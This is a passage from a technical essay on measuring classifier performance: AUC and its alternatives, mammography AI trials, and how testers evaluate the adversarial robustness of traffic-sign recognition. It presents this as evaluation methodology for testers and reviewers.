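P and Q are an extreme case. The slope of an ROC curve at a threshold determines the relative harm of misses and false alarms for which that threshold is best, and the share of images with scores on that stretch of the curve determines its weight in the AUC. If the classes are equally common, P's AUC puts 70% of the weight on a miss being 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 30% on misses being harmless by comparison. For Q, the weights are the same but misses and false alarms are swapped. The weighted average loss is 0.1 for both classifiers, which is why both AUCs are 0.8.

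Hand calls this incoherent, because the severity of a mistake depends on the problem, not the classifier. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling the one with the larger number taller. His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. If *c* is the severity of a miss divided by the combined severity of a miss and a false alarm, the default weight is 6*c*(1 − *c*), which is greatest when the two mistakes are equally severe.

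Hand admits that this default is partly arbitrary. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaces it for unbalanced problems with weights that treat mistakes on the rarer class as more serious. If the classes are equally common, the original H measure also gives P and Q the same value, since their curves are mirror images. Using the same weights for both makes the comparison fair, but a user who knows that misses are much worse than false alarms needs different weights.

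Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on users always choosing the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic, because users may not know the best threshold, and the best one on a validation set may not be the best on new data. They suppose instead that the user picks a random image and takes its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If all balances between the two kinds of mistake are equally likely, the expected loss is

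(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

for every classifier, so the AUC compares them all on the same terms. This is the 2001 result of Hand and Till about randomly chosen thresholds, restated as a loss.

Nobody would deliberately set a threshold at random, but the same authors also found a more realistic case. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, compare two models under three ways of setting the threshold, with all values of the cost share *c* equally likely:

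| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss, naive Bayes (AUC 0.79) | Expected loss, decision tree (AUC 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Always at a score of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At a score equal to the cost share | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of cases called positive equals the cost share | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The model with the higher AUC does better only in the last row, where the user sets the threshold by the order of the scores and ignores their values. With this method, the expected loss provably falls linearly as AUC rises.

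Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that the AUC is coherent when the user flags a fixed share of cases. But using it then means assuming that every share is equally likely, from almost no one to almost everyone, which they think rarely matches a real screening programme.

The two sides agree on the algebra but disagree about what stays the same when a user replaces one classifier with another. Hand's objection applies to a car, which must decide about each sign separately, so the relative harm of missing a stop sign and of braking needlessly determines how probable a stop sign must be before the car brakes. The reply by Flach and colleagues is more convincing for a clinic with time for a fixed number of examinations, because it flags the same number of cases whichever model it uses.

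The ISIC competition had a secondary prize based on the share of cancers found if a doctor examines the 15 highest-scoring lesions on each patient. The best entry reached 79%. A clinic that knows how many lesions per patient its doctors can examine can use a figure like this directly, without the AUC.

### Scoring only part of the curve

A user who knows roughly where the threshold will be can measure the area under only that part of the curve, called a partial AUC. The main ISIC prize used the area above a true positive rate of 80%, because a cancer test has to keep misses low. This measure ranges from 0 to 0.2, and random scores get about 0.02. P would get 0.05 and Q would get 0.128.

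If a user cares only about false positive rates up to 1%, the order of P and Q reverses. Over that range, P catches an average of 60.2% of the positives and Q only 1.25%. An evaluator therefore has to choose the range based on the application, and should do so before seeing the results.

The winning ISIC model scored 0.1726, so its false positive rate averaged 13.7% (1 − 0.1726/0.2) across sensitivities from 80% to 100%. The rate was about 4% at a sensitivity of 80% and 8% at 90%, so catching the last few cancers would require many more false alarms.

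Two models with nearly the same partial AUC can still differ in ways that matter at a particular threshold. Kurtansky and colleagues also tested versions of the winning model with some of its inputs removed. For melanoma, the full model and one reduced version had almost the same AUC (0.962 and 0.961) and partial AUC (0.169 and 0.168). To find 80% of melanomas, the full model flagged 212 lesions per melanoma and the reduced one flagged 157. To find 90%, the full model flagged fewer than the reduced one, 413 compared with 505. The test set had only 99 melanomas, so chance may explain some of these differences.

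Other measures set limits on the costs instead of on the curve. Ratigan and Cowen let the user give a range for the share of the total cost that false alarms could account for. This share depends on prevalence and the cost of each type of mistake. For each value in the range, they find the classifier's lowest-cost operating point and compute the fraction of all possible operating points that would have a higher cost. Their measure, the VOROS, is the average of these fractions. With one positive in 1,000 and a miss as costly as 100 false alarms, the fraction is 99.2% for P and 95.0% for Q.

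Flores and colleagues average over a limited range of prevalences, and their measure also penalises scores that are inaccurate as probabilities, so it better suits a user who sets the threshold by treating the score as a probability. Both methods still require someone to specify a range, but that is easier than giving exact costs.

### Subgroups with more missed cases

An operating point can also be acceptable on average but poor for one subgroup. Differences between subgroups within a class can lower its AUC, but a safety decision also requires the number of cases the system misses in each subgroup.

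*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examines the scores that an AI system gave to 13,896 mammograms, on a scale from 1 to 10. The sample included 1,254 cancers, far more than in ordinary screening. The system gave a score of 10 to 79.9% of the cancers and to about 9% of the examinations without cancer. It gave that score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. If a clinic followed up only mammograms with a score of 10, it would miss three in five of the interval cancers.

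Some interval cancers may not have been visible when the mammogram was taken, so the system's errors may not explain the whole gap. The same figure is also evidence in its favour, because the system gave the highest score to 122 of the 305 cancers that screening had missed.

### Changed conditions

An operating point measured in one place may not hold in another. Before the ISIC competition, a pilot study reported that a simple statistical model could find 95% of melanomas while flagging only a quarter of the lesions. Kurtansky and colleagues retested that model on their data from nine medical centres. The number of lesions it flagged per melanoma implies that it would need to flag about 39% of all lesions to find 90% of the melanomas.

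The model's AUC for melanoma on the new data was 0.893, which many authors would call excellent. The patients, centres and lighting all varied, so we can't tell from the retest which mattered most. The pilot's result may also have been partly luck. When the task changed from melanoma to any skin cancer, the model's AUC fell to 0.704 and its partial AUC fell to 0.032, which is not much better than random scores would get.

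Performance doesn't always drop in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a mammography system performed consistently across five screening services with different patients and practices. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled more women (6.5% compared with 5.5%). Kurtansky and colleagues advise testing a model on local patients before using it in a new clinic, and recalibrating it if necessary.

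### The Swedish mammography trial

The most direct way to learn how many cases a system finds is to measure it in use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI support. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them look for cancers.

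| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The ratio of interval cancer rates between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result met that standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, but the interval is also compatible with no change or a small increase.

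The review *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. About 28% of the women recalled in the AI group therefore had cancer.

According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the trial's sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

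These results describe the AI system and the radiologists together, at the thresholds used in the trial and with the real prevalence of cancer. An AUC for the software alone would leave out the radiologists, who can overrule it. The trial covers only one system in one national programme, so another country would need to check its own results.

### Where the AUC is useful

Trials of this size are expensive, and developers have to choose among models long before one starts. The AUC has advantages at that stage. Hand himself lists several, including that it is a single number and that everyone who computes it from the same data gets the same result. If one model's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, that model has both the higher AUC and the lower misclassification loss, whatever the prevalence and however the two kinds of error are weighted. A developer can check whether one curve is above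 the other by plotting both.

A very high AUC also guarantees something about each operating point. At any threshold, every missed positive scores below every negative that raises a false alarm. These pairs all count against the AUC, so

share of positives missed ≤ (1 − AUC) / false positive rate

For the worst digit in Nouri's experiment, with an AUC of 0.9994, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate misses at most 6% of the images. For the letter I, with an AUC of 0.9917, the bound is 83%, which is of little use. For an AUC of 0.8, the formula gives no guarantee at this false positive rate.

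An evaluator can use per-class AUC to find weak classes before anyone has agreed on thresholds or how serious each kind of error is. But a high AUC doesn't show that a class is safe when its mistakes are dangerous, so the evaluator should measure how often the classifier misses stop signs and how often it reports false ones at the car's actual threshold, even if "stop" has the highest AUC.

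## What evidence shows how easily a class can be attacked

A car's miss rate for ordinary stop signs describes signs that nobody has tampered with. A tester can estimate the miss rate for tampered signs, and so measure how easy stop signs are to attack, only after deciding who the attacker is and what they can do.

### Fixing the threat model

A threat model states the attacker's access, budget and goal. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) sets one out for cars on the market. The attacker can print a sticker or poster but can't see the car's software, so they design the pattern on a public network and hope it also works on the car. The goal is either to hide a real sign or to make a fake one appear. A tester has to measure both for the class "stop", because hiding moves images out of the class and faking moves images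 into it.

An L∞ budget suits an attacker who can edit the image file, like the dishonest dermatologist in the earlier example. It doesn't suit a sticker attack well, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

The test should also use the system's own decision rule. Most published studies count an attack as successful when it changes which class has the highest score. If a car reports a stop sign only when the score is above 0.8, an attacker who lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.79 has hidden the sign, even though "stop" still has the highest score.

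Resistance to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues measured an accuracy of 74.4% for an ordinary network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three networks built to resist L∞ attacks. Adversarial training does improve accuracy averaged over many kinds of corruption, but accuracy can still fall sharply on one kind, such as fog.

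### Robust accuracy and the smallest successful change

The simplest measure for a class is robust accuracy computed on that class's images alone. The share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify is 1 minus the ratio of the class's robust accuracy to its ordinary accuracy.

Robust accuracy describes only one budget, so two classes can have the same robust accuracy at 8/255 and very different robust accuracy at 2/255. Bosman and colleagues' digit networks similarly tied at one budget but not at another. A tester can avoid choosing a budget by searching for the smallest successful change to each image, *d*. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack have *d* = 0. The robust accuracy at any budget *ε* is then the share of images with *d* above *ε*, so the values of *d* give the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. The median of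 *d* describes a typical image, and the lowest tenth of values describes the easiest targets. If the search finds no successful change to an image, the tester should record *d* as "more than" the largest change tried, because leaving the image out would make the class look weaker than it is.

Both measures are noisy for classes with few test images. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* images is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class, but 7 points with 50 images.

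### A matrix of sources and targets

Neither measure shows which label the altered image receives. To find out, a tester runs targeted attacks and records the results in a table with a row for each source class and a column for each target class. Each entry is the share of correctly classified source images that the attack can make the classifier label as the target class within the budget.

The "stop" row shows how often the attack can turn images of stop signs into each other class, and the "stop" column shows how often it can turn images of other signs into "stop". A row can add up to more than 100%, because the attack may be able to turn the same image into several classes. For 43 traffic signs the table has 1,806 entries, so testing 50 images per entry takes about 90,000 attacks. Filling in only the rows and columns that matter for safety takes fewer.

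A low entry can be misleading. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) use a similar success rate in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* and point out that a value of zero implies nothing about accuracy. If an attack meant to turn "stop" into "speed limit 45" produces "yield" every time, its targeted success rate is zero, but the classifier still misclassifies every stop sign.

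### Bounds from attacks and from certificates

Attacks give only upper bounds on robustness, so a weak attack flatters the model. A certificate gives a lower bound. It is a proof that no change smaller than some radius *r* can alter the label of a particular image. The earlier bound, margin divided by *L*, is a certificate if somebody has proved the value of *L*. For each class, the share of images that are correctly labelled and have a radius of at least *ε* is the certified accuracy, and

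certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

Formal verification, which Bosman and colleagues used on their digit networks, becomes expensive as networks grow. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019 into a practical certificate for large networks, takes another route. It adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. If the true share of noisy copies with that label is at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, no L2 change smaller than

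*r* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.25, a share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% certifies 0.58. In practice the tester estimates *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. It also covers only the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it.

A certificate covers only changes within a given radius, measured in a particular norm. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image rules out L∞ attacks only up to about 2.3/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that much produces an L2 change of 0.5. No pixel-based certificate covers a sticker that changes the image by more than the certified radius.

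### AutoAttack and the RobustBench figures

Testers who write their own attacks can stop too early or choose poor settings, as the re-evaluated defences showed. AutoAttack removes most of these choices and counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a robust CIFAR-10 network labelled 46 of 50 images correctly. A simple PGD attack failed on 29 of those, giving a robust accuracy of 58%. AutoAttack's first component reduced the number to 27, and its second, which uses a loss based on ratios of logit differences, reduced it to 26, or 52%.

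Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures in a large set of earlier publications. Stronger attacks still lower reported robustness in newer fields. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* introduces a stronger attack on networks that compute with discrete pulses and concludes that researchers had significantly overestimated how robust these networks are.

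AutoAttack relies largely on gradients, so RobustBench restricts the defences it accepts. They need gradients that are generally non-zero, no randomness, and no optimisation loop when classifying an image, because defences that break these rules often just make gradients harder to follow. The leaders in the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with the benchmark's software are:

| Images and budget | Highest robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Ordinary network under attack |
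|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | not listed |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 0.00% |

Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is possible now. For one of the leading CIFAR-10 networks, Bunzel gives a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the leaderboard lists 73.10%, probably because RobustBench records the best known evaluation, including outside attacks that beat AutoAttack. If so, AutoAttack, the standard suite, overestimated this network's robust accuracy by about two points.

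Bunzel also compared the accuracy of robust networks on ordinary images with that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. A buyer who worries more about everyday mistakes than about attacks might reasonably choose an ordinary network.

None of these figures is for a single class. A robust accuracy of 73.71% over ten equal classes could mean one class is at zero and the other nine are at about 82%. That case is extreme, but the gaps reported earlier between cats and automobiles were large. Anyone can download most of the networks from RobustBench, run the same attack and count the results for each class.

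### Attacked AUC

An evaluator who already reports AUCs may prefer to keep the measure and recompute it on attacked images. The result depends heavily on which images the tester attacks. The earlier formula for an attack that always works assumed that the attacker alters the same share of the positives and the negatives. If the shares are *p* of the positives and *q* of the negatives, it becomes

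attacked AUC = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) × AUC on unaltered images

If the AUC for "stop" is 0.98, an attacker can lower it to 0.882 either by making one stop sign in ten score below every sign of another class, or by making one sign in ten from the other classes score above every stop sign. The first attack makes the car drive through junctions where it should stop, while the second makes it brake for no reason.

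*Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) traces how misleading inputs change the whole ROC curve. Its simulated classifier has a true positive rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 7% at its best threshold. When half of the inputs in each class mislead the classifier, both rates become 50%, which is no better than guessing. When 62.5% of the positives mislead it but the negatives are ordinary, the true positive rate falls to 37.5% and the false positive rate stays at 7%. Misleading inputs in one class change only the rate measured on that class.

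They then tested a malware detector on 4,000 files and 1,036 altered ones. From their counts, including the altered files raised the false positive rate from 18% to 35% and lowered the true positive rate from 75% to 60%. With twice as many altered files, both rates would have been worse, even though no file would have been easier to alter. An attacked AUC computed on such a mixture therefore depends on how many altered files it includes as well as on how weak the classifier is.

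Researchers have also tried to train classifiers to have a high AUC under attack. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *AdAUC* that ordinary adversarial training, which targets accuracy, may not help. In their illustration, an attack lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises the AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. These AUCs are consistent with ten images, three in one class and seven in the other. Of the 21 pairs with one image from each class, 15 would be ranked correctly before the attack and 16 after it.

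With only two classes, a well-aimed attack could hardly raise the AUC. If it lowers every positive's score and raises every negative's, no positive-negative pair can go from wrongly to correctly ranked. With many classes, an attack can easily raise the AUC of one of them. For example, an untargeted attack that makes a classifier label a dog as a fox may also lower the dog's cat score, which improves the one-vs-rest AUC of "cat". To find out whether other images can pass as cats, a tester has to attack them with "cat" as the target.

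Training on the AUC is awkward because it compares every positive with every negative, so the best change to one image depends on all the images of the other class. Hou and colleagues replace the count of misranked pairs with the squared loss (1 − *s*⁺ + *s*⁻)², where *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the scores of a positive and a negative. Averaged over all pairs, it equals

variance of *s*⁺ + variance of *s*⁻ + (1 − mean of *s*⁺ + mean of *s*⁻)²

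Once the two means are fixed, each image contributes to this sum separately, so PGD can attack the images one at a time. Training adjusts estimates of the means along with the network's weights. Hou and colleagues report that the method performs well on three data sets with rare classes. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) lists adversarial training among the areas where optimising the AUC has proved effective.

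A high AUC on attacked data needs checking, though, because the attack has to target the model being tested. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which uses loan records and not images, reports an AUC of 0.904 for logistic regression on unaltered data. After adversarial training, the AUC on attacked data is 0.947 or higher. A gradient attack aimed at a linear model can't raise its AUC, so if the attack had targeted the retrained model, that model would need an AUC of at least 0.947 on unaltered data, well above the 0.904 of the model trained on that data. It is more likely that the attack targeted an earlier model and left traces of the labels in the altered records, which the new model learned to use.

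Even a sound attacked AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can't replace the miss rate under attack at the car's own threshold.

### Single images

Images within a class can differ a lot in how easy they are to attack. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a way to rank them without using a classifier to judge robustness. They find the main object in the picture, measure how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel inside it, and average the result over the whole image. Images with small objects or weak textures get low values, which should mean they are easy to attack. For example, low-contrast underwater photographs of sturgeon were generally easier to attack than clear ones taken above water.

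Researchers ranked 50,000 ImageNet images and attacked them with a budget of 10/255, designing the attacks on one network and testing them on others. The average success rate was 13.39% higher on the tenth of images they rated easiest to attack than on images chosen at random. The gain was 6.79% for targeted attacks and 12.24% against adversarially trained networks.

Part of this gain may have nothing to do with attacks. They counted any wrong label after the attack as a success, and they ranked the full validation set, which includes images that the networks get wrong anyway. Small, faint objects are harder to recognise even without an attack. Counting only images that each network classified correctly before the attack would show how much of the effect remains.

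This pattern can help identify the easily attacked images that a class average can hide. If it holds for road signs, distant and badly lit signs would be the easiest to attack, and a test set of sharp close-ups would make the "stop" class look safer than it is.

### From image files to printed signs

An attack that works on a digital image may fail on a printed sign, because distance, angle and light change how the sign looks to the camera. Pavlitska and colleagues designed attacks on a stop sign for each of several networks, printed the altered signs, and moved a camera towards them. One version of the attack limits the visible changes, and the other allows more obvious ones.

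| Network and training data | Accuracy, unaltered signs | Success, inconspicuous attack | Success, visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, US signs | 99.71% | 100% | 100% |
| Large, US signs | 99.78% | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| Spatial transformer, US signs | 99.85% | 0% | 0% |
| Small, German signs | 98.13% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| Large, German signs | 98.91% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Spatial transformer, German signs | 99.43% | 0% | 100% |

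The three networks for US signs score within 0.14 points of each other on unaltered signs, but under attack they range from total failure to complete resistance. For the spatial transformer network, which first learns to straighten the image, the attack's success depended on the medium. In the digital test on US signs, the visible attack made it classify the sign as "speed limit 45" with 99.99% confidence, but the printed version never succeeded. These results come from one sign pinned to a white wall, so they can't establish an attack success rate for stop signs in general.

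Wang and colleagues then drove four car models from popular brands past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on a rooftop car park. They used three published hiding attacks, each designed on two different networks. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. Only two worked, a success rate of 6.67%, although the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks moved from one network to another.

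Both successful attacks were against the stop sign function of the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The class "stop" therefore did worse (2 of 12 combinations) than the speed limit (0 of 18), but only because of that one car. Three runs are also very few, since an attack that succeeds 63% of the time would fail all three in about one case in twenty.

Part of the gap between laboratory and road results may arise because some cars store a sign in memory after recognising it. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it and waited for up to a minute. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, while a fake sign needs to work only once. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, an attack that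 hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it throughout only 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A fake sign that works just 10% of the time at each moment is recognised in 65% of approaches.

When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks in this way, some success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. But memory can't explain all the attacks' failures on the road, because the one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it.

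Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, also calls the usual measures poor indicators of how systems perform against real attacks. They can overstate or understate the threat. One of the two attacks that always fooled the car had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%.

### What EU law and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats accuracy and resistance to attack separately. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Another paragraph, on cybersecurity, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. An AUC could support the accuracy declaration, but it would not be evidence for the cybersecurity requirement. The article sets no minimum value for accuracy or cybersecurity.

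Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so providers need to check which date applies to their system. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle-approval law. Future AI rules under that law must take the Act's requirements into account.

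NIST's 2025 taxonomy, a voluntary reference document, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which makes it a useful checklist for writing a threat model. NIST also treats accuracy and adversarial robustness as distinct attributes of a trustworthy system, and warns that optimising for accuracy alone tends to reduce robustness.

### A worked report for "stop"

Suppose a tester has 500 images of stop signs and 10,000 of other signs. The threat model covers two attackers, one who can alter the camera's image files within an L∞ budget of 8/255 and one who can only put stickers on signs. An attack counts as successful if it changes the car's final decision. The results are invented.

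| Question | Number that answers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do stop signs outscore other signs? | One-vs-rest AUC | 0.999 |
| How many ordinary stop signs does the car miss? | Miss rate at its threshold | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| How often does it see a false one? | False positive rate at its threshold | 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) |
| How many recognised stop signs can a file attack hide? | Share flipped by a strong attack suite | 310 of 496 (62.5%) |
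| How many are provably safe from it? | Certified accuracy | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| How large a change does a typical sign need? | Median smallest successful change | 6/255 |
| Can the attack produce the most dangerous mistake? | Matrix entry from "stop" to "priority road" | 45 of 496 (9.1%) |
| Can other signs pass as stop signs? | Targeted success into "stop" | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Do stickers hide the sign on the road? | Share of drives in which the car misses it | 3 of 60 (5%) |

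The attack leaves 186 of the 500 signs recognised, so the true robust accuracy is between 12% and 37.2%. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a better proof method could raise the lower bound.

If nobody outside the company can access the camera's files, the sticker result matters most. It has a 95% interval of about 1% to 14% and covers only the stickers the tester tried, at the speeds and in the light of those 60 drives. Before approving the car, a reviewer would probably want more drives and a sticker designed against this system. The tester would also have to repeat the attacks after each software update, because the new version may have the same AUC but different weaknesses.
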